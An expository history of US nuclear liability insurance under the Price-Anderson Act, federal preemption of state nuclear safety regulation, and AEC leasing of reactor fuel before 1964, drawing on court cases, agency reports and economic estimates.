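In February 1957 the pools quoted their first annual prices for liability cover, $130,000 for Yankee Rowe and $250,000 for Dresden. The first million dollars of cover cost the most, and its price depended on the reactor's type, size, use, location and containment. Each million above $40 million cost only 2.5 per cent as much, with a minimum of $1,000, presumably because the insurers expected small claims to be much more common than large ones. The insurers acknowledged that the prices were provisional and promised to return much of the premiums after ten years if there were no sizeable losses.

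The insurers priced cautiously, charging for their uncertainty about the risk as well as for the risk itself. Even if one reactor in every thousand had used up $60 million of cover each year, annual claims would have averaged $60,000 per reactor, less than a quarter of Dresden's premium.

### Where the $500 million came from

Power companies and manufacturers wanted the government to cover losses above what the pools would pay. An expert panel led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney disagreed. It told the Joint Committee in January 1956 that federal insurance should be a last resort and that there were still two or three years to learn more. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, had said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not hold up Indian Point, but by March 1956 he had changed his mind. He told the committee at a closed meeting that his company would build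 the reactor but would not load fuel without protection. Other utilities said they would not even start building.

The AEC proposed to cover all damage beyond what private insurance covered. Its staff argued that nobody could estimate the largest possible loss, so any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims short. Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

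Commissioner Willard Libby then weakened the AEC's case. He testified that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would do $50 million to $200 million of damage, and Anderson asked whether $560 million wouldn't cover nearly everything. But companies were planning much larger plants. In June the AEC sent the committee new figures showing that such an accident at a plant generating 200 megawatts of electricity, the size of Dresden, might do $180 million to $900 million of damage. The top of that range was well above $560 million, but the committee kept its limit.

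The indemnity bill did not come to a vote in 1956. Democrats had just lost the fight over the Gore-Holifield bill and were unwilling to help private companies. The delay gave the AEC time to study the danger of a reactor accident more carefully.

### WASH-740

In July 1956, Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a full estimate of the damage a runaway reactor could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, did most of the work. The commission published the estimate in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

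The Brookhaven group imagined a reactor generating 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, near a large body of water and about thirty miles from a major city. It had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly all the fission products it would ever contain. The scientists worked through three accidents:

- The fuel released its fission products, but the containment held. Nobody outside was likely to be hurt, and the costs came from evacuating people and keeping them off their land.
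- All the radioactive gases and iodine escaped, along with 1 per cent of the strontium. Between 2 and 900 people received fatal doses, and between 10 and 13,000 were injured.
- Half of all the fission products escaped. Up to 3,400 people died and 43,000 were injured, and property damage ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion.

The ranges were wide because the results depended on the weather and the size of the radioactive particles. Even the worst accident might kill nobody if the wind was favourable. The group chose pessimistic values where it was unsure, but warned that worse combinations of conditions were possible and refused to set an upper limit on the damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives much higher figures from a 1965 update, with 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage.

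The scientists were even less certain how likely such accidents were. Reactors had a good safety record, but there had been too few of them for reliable statistics. The Brookhaven group considered multiplying the chances of each failure, but nobody knew those chances well enough, so it turned to expert opinion. Many specialists refused to give a number. Those who agreed put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The group warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

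The report still used the most pessimistic estimate of the odds in a calculation. If each of a hundred reactors had one chance in 100,000 of a major release each year, and each release killed 3,000 people, there would be an average of three deaths a year. An American's annual risk of dying this way would be about one in fifty million, compared with one in five thousand for a car accident. The comparison was reassuring, but it averaged deaths that would come all at once, and an insurer that could cover three deaths every year might be bankrupted by 3,000 from a single accident.

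AEC chairman Lewis Strauss presented the study to the Joint Committee on 25 March 1957 as evidence that a catastrophe was very unlikely and as a reason to pass the bill. The next day McCune said that General Electric would stop work on Dresden unless Congress passed it. Congressman Chet Holifield drew the opposite conclusion from the study, arguing that the government would be taking on billions of dollars of risk to subsidise an industry. He was the only committee member to vote against the bill. The House had trouble keeping a quorum during the debate.

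### What Congress passed in 1957

The owner of a large nuclear plant had to buy all the private liability insurance available, which was $60 million. If an accident cost more, the government would pay the next $500 million. Total liability for an accident was limited to $560 million. If that was not enough, a court would divide it among the victims, and Congress could decide whether to add more. Anderson used the same law to make the ACRS a permanent body and open reactor licensing to the public.

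The protection covered everyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Victims did not have to work out which company had made a faulty part, because the same fund would pay regardless. A mistake in one reactor therefore could not bankrupt a manufacturer such as General Electric.

The total of $560 million was only 8 per cent of the $7 billion loss in WASH-740, and the private insurance was less than 1 per cent. Victims would have had to bear the other $6.4 billion unless Congress voted to help them.

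The federal cover was also very cheap. Budget officials had insisted on a fee, because free protection would be a subsidy. Congress set it at $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat a commercial plant could produce, and let the AEC charge less for plants with section 104 licences, which the early plants held. Dresden would pay at most $18,900 a year for $500 million of government cover. At the pools' minimum rate of $1,000 per million, the same cover would have cost $500,000, and the insurers would not sell that much at any price.

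### How the industry's money replaced the government's

*Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021) contains the NRC chairman's edits to a draft of the agency's 2021 report to Congress, which describes how the indemnity has changed since 1957. In 1965 Congress decided to reduce federal cover by one dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. Additional private insurance therefore saved the government money but did not raise the $560 million limit on compensation for victims.

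In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of nuclear accidents to claim compensation. Many states still required them to prove that somebody had been at fault, which would be very difficult without access to a reactor's records. After the change, if the AEC declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", companies had to give up most of their legal defences. Victims had to prove only that radioactive material from the accident had harmed them and how much the harm had cost. They had to sue within three years of discovering the harm and its cause. At first companies could also reject claims made more than ten years after the accident, which might have excluded many people with cancer. Congress extended this limit to twenty years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988.

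The 1975 law also made reactor owners insure each other. If an accident cost more than private insurance would pay, owners would have to contribute up to $5 million for each large reactor they had. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay nothing until an accident happens. In November 1982 the eightieth large reactor received its licence. Eighty payments of $5 million came to $400 million, and private insurance had reached $160 million, so the industry could cover the whole $560 million liability limit. Federal indemnity for large reactors therefore ended, and the limit then rose with each new reactor.

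Congress raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and linked it to inflation. By February 2025 it was about $158 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for legislators.

| | 1957 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per plant | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | None | $15.0 billion (95 reactors × $158 million) |
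| Federal indemnity | $500 million | None |
| Total available | $560 million | $15.5 billion |
| Worst loss in WASH-740 | $7 billion | About $62 billion in 2019 prices |
| Share of that loss covered | 8 per cent | About 25 per cent |

A 5 per cent surcharge, mainly for legal costs and claims above the limit, could bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The table makes the current system look slightly better than it is, because prices have risen since 2019. Other estimates of the damage from a severe accident also exceed the cover. Reactor owners who applied to renew their licences calculated that the most extreme accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. That accident involved three reactors, and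 the Service calculates that the American limit for a similar one would be $47.8 billion.

Victims might also have to wait for the money. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so it would take more than six years to collect the full $158 million for each reactor. The size of the fund depends on how many reactors are in the scheme, not on how much harm an accident does, and the fund shrinks by $158 million each time a reactor leaves.

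The federal government still indemnifies small reactors under the 1957 limit. NuScale, an American reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, the whole plant would need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. With all six reactors, the plant could generate 462 megawatts, more than twice as much as Dresden. Compensation for an accident there would still have the same dollar limit as in 1957, when $560 million was worth about as much as $5 billion in 2019.

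The renewals have become longer. Hanson's marked-up draft recommended extending the scheme by ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it as old reactors closed and new types appeared. The final report, *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), went to Congress with a letter in which the NRC recommended only modest changes. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by forty years.

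### Duke Power and the limit on compensation

The AEC's lawyers worried in 1956 that a cap on damages might be unconstitutional. The question reached the Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two plants under construction in North and South Carolina argued that the cap took away their right to full compensation and gave them nothing adequate in return. A federal judge had agreed, and had also found that the cap encouraged companies to be irresponsible about safety.

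The Supreme Court reversed his decision without dissent, though three justices thought the courts should not have heard the case. Before it could rule on the cap, the Court had to decide whether the law had harmed the residents. Congress had intended the cap to encourage the building of nuclear plants, and the Court found that Duke Power would probably not have completed these plants without the Act. Because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, the Court held that the law had harmed the residents and that they could sue.

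Chief Justice Warren Burger, who as an appeals judge had sided with the AEC in the Fermi case, wrote the main opinion. He held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage private nuclear power. The Act gave victims a guaranteed fund, removed the need to prove fault and included a promise Congress made in 1975 to take whatever further action was necessary. Without it, he argued, they would have an unlimited claim against a company that might be unable to pay.

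This is a strong argument for compulsory insurance and for the 1966 waiver, but a weaker one for the cap. A fund can guarantee victims a minimum without setting a maximum. The AEC proposed this in 1956, when it wanted the government to pay all claims above the private insurance. That plan would have given victims more protection without giving companies less. Congress chose a cap mainly to limit the government's bill, and kept it after the industry had taken over the payments. The promise of further help is also uncertain, because Congress has set up a procedure for considering it but no source of money. Victims could not turn to their own property insurers either, since ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents.

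### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came on 28 March 1979, when part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The containment held, and the accident caused no detectable health effects. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living near the plant to leave.

Insurance adjusters immediately gave families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not need, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). People sent back several thousand dollars. The pools also paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action for economic losses. The last lawsuits ended in 2003.

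The pools spent about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was well below the $140 million of private cover that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says was available, or the $160 million in Hanson's draft, so neither the government nor other reactor owners had to contribute. The accident showed that the pools could pay small claims quickly, but it did not test the retrospective premiums or the cap. The NRC also decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the 1966 waiver did not apply, and people who wanted compensation for illness still had to sue in the ordinary way.

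### How much the cap is worth

Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a budget watchdog, calls the Act a major subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters have replied that taxpayers have never had to pay for an accident above the limit, and that electricity customers already pay for the insurance. The economist Anthony Heyes answers both points in *Regulation* (2002), a policy magazine. If the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he writes, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. He adds that customers' premiums do not cover losses above the limit. He is right that this is a subsidy, and the NRC reached the same conclusion in 1983, but its size is harder to determine.

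Most estimates start from what owners would have to pay for full insurance. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, used the premiums of the time to estimate that the extra cover would cost $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used a more elaborate version of this method. They extrapolated from the prices insurers charged for the cover they sold to the much larger losses that nobody insured. Their highest estimate was $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

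| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 (2001 dollars) | Extra cost of full insurance, based on premiums of the time |
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Up to $33 million (2001 dollars) | Pattern of premiums extended to uninsured losses |
| Energy Information Administration, 1992 | About $30 million (1991 dollars) | Probably taken from Dubin and Rothwell |
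| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | Up to $3.3 million to $8.3 million (2001 dollars) | Dubin and Rothwell's method, corrected |

Grist, an environmental news site, attributes the figure of about $30 million to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency. The figure is so close to Dubin and Rothwell's estimate that it is probably not separate evidence. Heyes knew of no formal estimates besides theirs and his own.

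The estimates disagree mainly because they depend on accidents that have never happened. The numbers in WASH-740 show how much difference this makes. The 1957 scheme left $6.4 billion of the worst loss uncovered. The average uncovered cost per reactor was $64,000 a year if the annual chance of that loss was one in 100,000, but only about $6 a year if the chance was one in a billion.

Using insurance prices does not solve the problem, because it assumes that insurers know the true odds and set their prices accordingly. Heyes admits in *Regulation* that nobody in the insurance companies knows them, and he calls both his own estimate and the one he corrected unreliable at best. The pools' first prices suggest he is right, since they were far higher than the experts' odds could justify.

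The answer also depends on what would replace the cap. If the law made owners insure against every possible loss, the coverage could be enormously expensive, or insurers might refuse to sell it. If Congress removed the cap without requiring more insurance, an owner could go bankrupt and leave most of the claims unpaid. Because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, the cap is worth less to a small company than full insurance would cost.

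Even the high estimates of the subsidy are small compared with a reactor's sales. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, compares a subsidy of $2.3 million with yearly sales of about $744 million, which assumes that the reactor never stops. At the 90 per cent output the post mentions, sales would be about $670 million and the subsidy about 0.3 per cent of them. Dubin and Rothwell's $33 million would be about 5 per cent. Heyes also gives a figure of 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would make the subsidy huge, but this does not match his own work, since $3.3 million spread over a large reactor's yearly output comes to about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour.

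The liability cap was probably worth much more to General Electric than estimates based on expected losses suggest, because it removed a small chance that a single accident would ruin the company. This helps explain why General Electric threatened to leave the industry over a benefit worth so little on average.

### Whether the cap makes owners careless

Holifield thought the insurers' refusal to cover the full risk was a warning. In 1956 he argued that the bill would let companies take chances with the lives of people in nearby cities, and that the government should first build reactors at isolated sites. Economists use the term moral hazard for this problem, in which people take less care when somebody else will pay for their mistakes.

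In the Duke Power case, Burger answered that a utility would suffer heavily from an accident even with the cap. The accident at Three Mile Island supports him. Cleaning up the plant took about twelve years and cost $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurance pools paid in claims and expenses. The NRC responded by requiring owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage at their own sites. This ensures there is money for the cleanup, but it also reduces the owner's loss from an accident.

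The cap probably has little effect on a small company with one plant, which a serious accident would bankrupt in any case. It matters more for large manufacturers. General Electric had enough money to be worth suing, and the Act protected it completely from claims by the public.

Defenders also point out that insurers have their own reasons to want safe reactors. The pools charged more for riskier plants and drew up inspection procedures, and the executives who advised the AEC in 1955 insisted on strict safety standards and continued review by outside experts. But because the pools could lose no more than $60 million on a plant in 1957, they had good reason to prevent accidents of that size but no financial reason to care whether a larger one cost $100 million or $7 billion.

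Retrospective premiums gave owners a reason to put pressure on careless competitors, since an accident at one plant could now cost every other owner $158 million per reactor. But all large reactors owe the same amount, so an owner pays no less for running its own reactors carefully.

Because owners do not face the full cost of a catastrophe, Heyes concludes that the public has to rely more heavily on the NRC, and he is sceptical of regulators. His best evidence comes from a Canadian court case in the 1990s over a similar cap. The economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company. The memo showed that the company had some freedom over safety decisions even under regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending. Winter was sure that the cap made an accident more likely, but told the court he could not say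 by how much.

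## Federal control of nuclear safety and the limits on the states

If the liability cap leaves the public dependent on regulators, it matters who those regulators are. American states had traditionally protected public health, and state commissions supervised electric utilities. The federal government took sole charge of radiation safety at reactors, while the states kept authority over whether they needed a plant and what its electricity should cost. Congress never defined this division clearly, so judges worked it out case by case.

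### What the 1954 Act left unclear

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress mentioned the states only in passing. It preserved their authority over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear electricity, but did not say whether they could make safety rules for reactors. States could clearly regulate X-ray machines, radium and particle accelerators, because the Act did not cover them.

The AEC believed it had sole authority over everything else. Harold Price, its licensing chief, feared "conflict and confusion" if each state wrote its own rules. In July 1955 the AEC met officials from thirty-eight states, several of whom wanted to take over some of its work. Most states worried that strict rules would drive the nuclear industry away, and Governor LeRoy Collins of Florida said nuclear power could bring the South "economic emancipation".

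In January 1956 Congressman Carl Durham proposed that the AEC hand over to a state any safety task that its governor certified it could perform. In July, during the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Senator Clinton Anderson introduced a milder bill that let the AEC judge whether a state could do the work. Commissioner Willard Libby worried that states would start regulating "before they know an isotope from a cow".

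The AEC responded in 1957 with a plan to let states set and enforce radiation standards but not license anything. State officials then persuaded the AEC to require only that state standards be "not in conflict" with its own, which would have allowed stricter ones. This alarmed the industry. In 1958 an Arizona legislator proposed banning reactors within sixty miles of any city of more than ten thousand people. That bill died in committee, but in December Minnesota's Board of Health began requiring its own approval before anyone built or ran a reactor.

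### How Congress divided the field in 1959

By 1959 the AEC had given up on shared federal and state control. Trained staff were scarce, companies would have to satisfy two regulators, and each regulator might assume that the other had done the work. The AEC's new bill assigned each activity to either the federal government or the states. Congress made few changes, and Eisenhower signed the bill that September.

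The result was section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act, in which the U.S. Congress let the AEC transfer some of its powers to a state by agreement with the governor:

- **What a state could take over:** radioisotopes and other by-products of reactors, unenriched uranium and thorium, and amounts of special nuclear material too small to sustain a chain reaction.
- **What stayed federal:** the construction and operation of reactors, imports and exports, the dumping of waste at sea, and the disposal of other materials that the AEC considered too hazardous to hand over.

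A state's programme had to be adequate and "compatible" with the AEC's, and the AEC could take its powers back. When a company applied for a reactor licence, the state could give evidence, question witnesses and offer advice, but it had no veto. A New York official had asked for a veto over reactor sites, but other witnesses doubted that states had the expertise. Congress also provided that nothing in the section affected state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", a clause that became very important in court.

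Kentucky signed the first agreement in February 1962, and five other states followed by May 1963. Virginia, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Michigan held back because they did not accept that the federal government could take over their health and safety powers. The programme grew slowly, and Vermont became the thirty-ninth agreement state in 2019.

A state could be as keen as the AEC to promote the nuclear industry. Kentucky wanted the new powers partly to attract nuclear businesses. Within about two years its licence holders had increased from 85 to 165, and a former state official called the results almost "spectacular". The state had also licensed a burial ground for low-level waste at Maxey Flats. Radioactive material leaked from the trenches, the site closed in 1977, and the federal government later listed it among the country's worst toxic waste sites.

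### Minnesota's stricter limits

In June 1967 the AEC let Northern States Power start building a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi River. Two years later the state's Pollution Control Agency told the company to keep radioactive releases to about 3 per cent of what the AEC allowed, according to Walker and Wellock. The company sued, arguing that only the AEC could set such limits.

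In *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for the company by two votes to one. Both sides agreed that the Act did not expressly exclude the states, and nothing showed that the company could not meet both federal and state limits. The court had to decide whether Congress had implicitly preempted state law, meaning that federal law displaced it.

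The majority based its answer on the 1959 amendment. Congress had recognised a state's authority over radiation hazards while an agreement was in force, which would have been unnecessary if the state already had that authority. By preserving state power for other purposes, Congress also implied that it was not preserving state power over radiation. The Joint Committee wrote explicitly in its report on the bill that reactors would "remain the exclusive responsibility of the Commission". The judges added that limits on releases affected a reactor's whole design, so the AEC could not easily separate the limits from the design. They feared that states might be "so overprotective" that they would needlessly hold back nuclear power.

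Judge Van Oosterhout dissented, reading the federal limits as a minimum that states could tighten but not relax. Congress could easily have excluded the states explicitly, as the Joint Committee's lawyer had suggested in 1959. Robert Lowenstein of the AEC had replied that the bill already made preemption clear, but that its precise extent was better left to the courts. Van Oosterhout accepted that a state might go too far, but the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Minnesota had.

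The committee's report makes the majority's account of what Congress intended more convincing. But the judges did not determine whether Minnesota's limits would have done any harm. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion in 1972, and states lost the power to set their own limits on radioactive releases from reactors.

The AEC's limits were based on a dose of 0.5 rem a year to a person who stood at the plant boundary day and night. In June 1971, before the appeals court ruled, the AEC proposed new "design objectives" that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, a larger cut than Minnesota had demanded. The NRC adopted a final version in 1975, with objectives for each reactor of 0.003 rem a year to the whole body from liquid releases and 0.005 rem from gases.

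Minnesota deserves only part of the credit. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought they greatly exaggerated the danger, but Walker and Wellock write that the AEC wanted to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal. It could do so with little change at most plants, which in 1968 had released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases.

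### California's halt on new plants

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Utilities had expected to send used fuel away for reprocessing, so they had built only small storage pools. The reprocessing industry had not developed as they hoped, and a plant with a full pool might have to shut down.

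Two utilities challenged the law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government controlled all nuclear safety except for limited powers Congress had given the states. A state could not regulate how a company built or ran a reactor, even for reasons other than safety. It also could not ban new plants on safety grounds. But it could decide whether it needed a plant and whether the plant made economic sense.

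The case therefore depended on California's reasons. A committee of the state legislature had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The utilities thought this was a pretext, because the law had grown out of Proposition 15, a failed ballot measure that was more openly about safety, and because another state commission could already reject uneconomic plants. White declined to search for the legislature's true motive. He argued that legislators vote for different reasons, and that a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could refuse them one by one on economic grounds anyway.

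The utilities also argued that California was frustrating Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power. White agreed that this was still a federal aim, but not "at all costs". The NRC had found it safe to keep licensing reactors while the search for a waste site continued, but that did not make building them a good investment. In 1982 the Senate had voted to declare that federal waste legislation met any legal requirement for an approved disposal method, but the House removed that language to avoid overriding state laws like California's.

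Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would have let a state ban new plants for safety reasons too. Under their view, courts would not have had to judge a legislature's motives, and a state could have openly given its real reason for refusing a plant. Other states passed similar conditions on new plants, though Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022.

### Karen Silkwood and the power of juries

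Karen Silkwood worked as a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel factory in Oklahoma. In November 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. Her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others from doing the same.

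Kerr-McGee argued that a state could not punish unsafe conduct in a field where it could not make safety rules. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). Justice White's majority opinion relied on the history of the Price-Anderson Act, which limited nuclear liability in 1957. Congress had assumed that victims would sue under state law, and White saw no sign that it wanted to exclude punitive damages. He admitted there was a tension between allowing states to award these damages and giving the federal government exclusive control of safety, but thought Congress had accepted it.

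The dissenters objected that the jury was in effect regulating safety. They had a point, because a $10 million award can change a company's behaviour as much as a rule can. But without state tort law, injured people might have had no way to obtain compensation, since Congress had not created a federal system to replace it.

The case settled for $1.38 million in 1986. Two years later Congress prohibited punitive damages against companies in cases where the federal government would have to pay under an indemnity. Federal appeals courts have also held, including in the Three Mile Island lawsuits, that companies meet their duty of care if they keep radiation within federal limits. Victims can still sue under state law, but juries have much less room to apply a stricter standard than the NRC's.

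### Later fights over motive

Vermont tested how far a state could rely on economic reasons. It passed laws requiring the legislature's approval for the Vermont Yankee reactor to keep running after March 2012. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court found from the legislative record that safety had been a main concern. Legislators had discussed finding another word for "safety." The court struck down the laws, but the owner closed the plant in 2014 because it was losing money.

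The Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine a very large uranium deposit in Virginia, which had banned uranium mining since the 1980s. The company argued that the state was really worried about radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which the NRC regulates. The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others held that Congress had left mining on private land to the states, and that judges should not look for hidden motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed about mining but did not join his broader argument about motives. The dissenters thought that a state could not use its power over mining to control radiation hazards later in the process. The decision has therefore left unsettled how closely a court should examine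 the reasons for a law like California's.

A state law is less likely to survive a preemption challenge if it regulates radioactive releases directly. In 2023 New York banned the closed Indian Point plant from releasing radioactive water into the Hudson River. The state defended the law as a way to protect the local economy, but in September 2025 a federal district judge ruled that federal law preempted it.

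States can also lose their chance to challenge a federal licence in court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a licence for a private spent-fuel storage facility because it had only sent comments to the NRC and had not become a party to the licensing proceeding.

### One standard or a minimum standard

Under these rulings, states generally cannot regulate radiation safety at reactors. They keep power over the need for a plant, its cost, land use and claims for damages, as long as they do not use that power to set safety rules.

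There were good reasons for a single federal standard. In the 1950s few states had people who could judge a reactor design, and manufacturers could hardly standardise their plants if each state required different equipment. Inconsistent rules could also have made reactors harder to inspect and understand. These reasons strongly support federal control of design and a national minimum, but they are weaker grounds for stopping a state from demanding lower radioactive releases from a plant that could achieve them.

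The appeals court in the Minnesota case trusted the AEC to balance safety against industrial growth. But Congress had also told the AEC to promote nuclear power, so the states had reason to doubt that it would balance the two fairly. The AEC's own hundredfold cut in its limits shows that they had been looser than the technology required, though not that they had been dangerous.

Congress later made exceptions for states that wanted stricter rules. In 1977 it let states set tighter limits on radioactive air emissions, which reversed part of the Minnesota decision. In 1978 it let agreement states adopt stricter standards for waste from uranium mills. In 1992 it cancelled the NRC's plan to stop regulating some low-level waste, and let states regulate the disposal of any such waste that the NRC exempted in future.

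Van Oosterhout's approach could have worked more widely. States could have set stricter release limits, and a company could have asked a court to strike down unreasonable ones. This would have led to more lawsuits, but the existing rule also produced many, and it gave states a poor choice. A state that would have accepted a cleaner reactor could not require one, but it could refuse any reactor if it gave an economic reason.

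## Government ownership of nuclear fuel until 1964

The federal government controlled reactor safety and, until 1964, also owned the fuel in every private reactor. Utilities had to rent enriched uranium from the AEC and sell the agency the plutonium their reactors produced. Congress ended compulsory government ownership in August 1964, but the government kept its monopoly on uranium enrichment for decades longer.

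### Why Congress kept the fuel

In 1954 the Joint Committee kept nuclear fuel under federal ownership because the fuel could also be used to make bombs. The AEC and most of the industry had advised against this. Industry may not have objected very strongly, though, since Holl and colleagues list federal fuel ownership among the provisions that industry spokesmen supported in the debates on the bill.

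The committee had reason to worry. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a cost study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Albrecht (1959) estimated that used fuel would contain about five grams of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium recovered. The 225-megawatt plant in the study would replace 28 tonnes of uranium a year, so each year's used fuel would contain about 140 kilograms of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms, though plutonium from a power reactor is harder to make into a weapon.

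But government ownership did little to prevent theft or misuse, because companies kept rented fuel in the same buildings where they would have kept their own. The licence mattered more, because in the 1954 Act the U.S. Congress banned unauthorised transfers and told the AEC to distribute material only on terms that would prevent any user from building a weapon. The government could have imposed the same conditions on privately owned fuel, as it did after 1964.

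### How the leases worked

Each year the President decided how much material the AEC should produce and how much it could distribute. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of uranium 235 available for civilian use at home and the same amount for use abroad. A company licensed to possess some of this material signed a standard lease. Many companies also handled uranium for government contracts under separate arrangements. Gerety (1964), in *AEC Contractual Arrangements for Handling Special Nuclear Material*, describes the difficulty of keeping track of leased and contract material in the same plant.

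Congress required the AEC to charge commercial licence holders for using fuel, but let it decide whether to charge for fuel used in research and demonstration reactors. All the early power plants counted as research or demonstration reactors, so the AEC could waive their fuel charges under its demonstration programme.

In its semiannual report of January 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) published its uranium prices for sales and leases. A kilogram cost $40.50 if barely enriched, $375.50 at 3 per cent uranium 235 and $15,361 at 90 per cent. By 1959, according to Albrecht, companies paid a yearly rent of 4 per cent of the fuel's value, plus the value it lost as the uranium 235 burned.

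Suppose a utility held 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent. Each year it replaced 5 tonnes, in which the uranium 235 had fallen to 2 per cent.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 20,000 kg × $375.50 × 4% | $300,400 |
| Uranium 235 burned | 5,000 kg × ($375.50 − $220.00) | $777,500 |
| Plutonium sold to the AEC | 5,000 kg × 5 g × $12 | −$300,000 |
| Net payment | | $777,900 |

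This leaves out the small loss of uranium during use and the cost of making fuel rods and chemically separating the used fuel. The utility also had to turn the plutonium into metal, which cost about $1.50 a gram.

The AEC could guarantee its plutonium prices for seven years at a time. Its first guaranteed prices, which ran to June 1962, were secret. In November 1956 it announced a public price of $12 a gram for the year after those prices expired, and said it would keep extending the guarantee so that reactor owners always knew the price at least six years ahead. The $12 price was the AEC's estimate of what plutonium would be worth as reactor fuel once engineers had found a practical way to use it.

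By February 1959 the AEC was offering to pay $30 a gram until June 1963. At that price the utility in the example would have paid $327,900 a year, less than half as much. Albrecht noted that few power plants would be able to use the offer, and most people expected the price to fall back to $12.

### Cheap rent and its effects

Leasing helped the government keep track of dangerous material. A company's charges depended on how much uranium it held, how much it returned and how far the enrichment had fallen, so both sides needed careful measurements. Leasing also gave the AEC a lot of power over the cost of nuclear electricity, since the agency set the price of the fuel, the rent and the value of the plutonium.

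It used that power to help the industry. The 4 per cent rent was little more than the government paid to borrow, while Albrecht thought a reactor owner would need a return of about 12 per cent on money tied up in fuel. At that rate, owning the 20 tonnes would have cost the utility in the example $901,200 a year, instead of $300,400 in rent.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated in its report for 1964 that buying fuel instead of renting it would add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (tenths of a cent) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour at most reactors. Albrecht calculated that nuclear fuel had to cost no more than 1.25 mills per kilowatt-hour in total for a plant to compete with cheap coal. The low rent was therefore worth about a sixth to a third of that limit.

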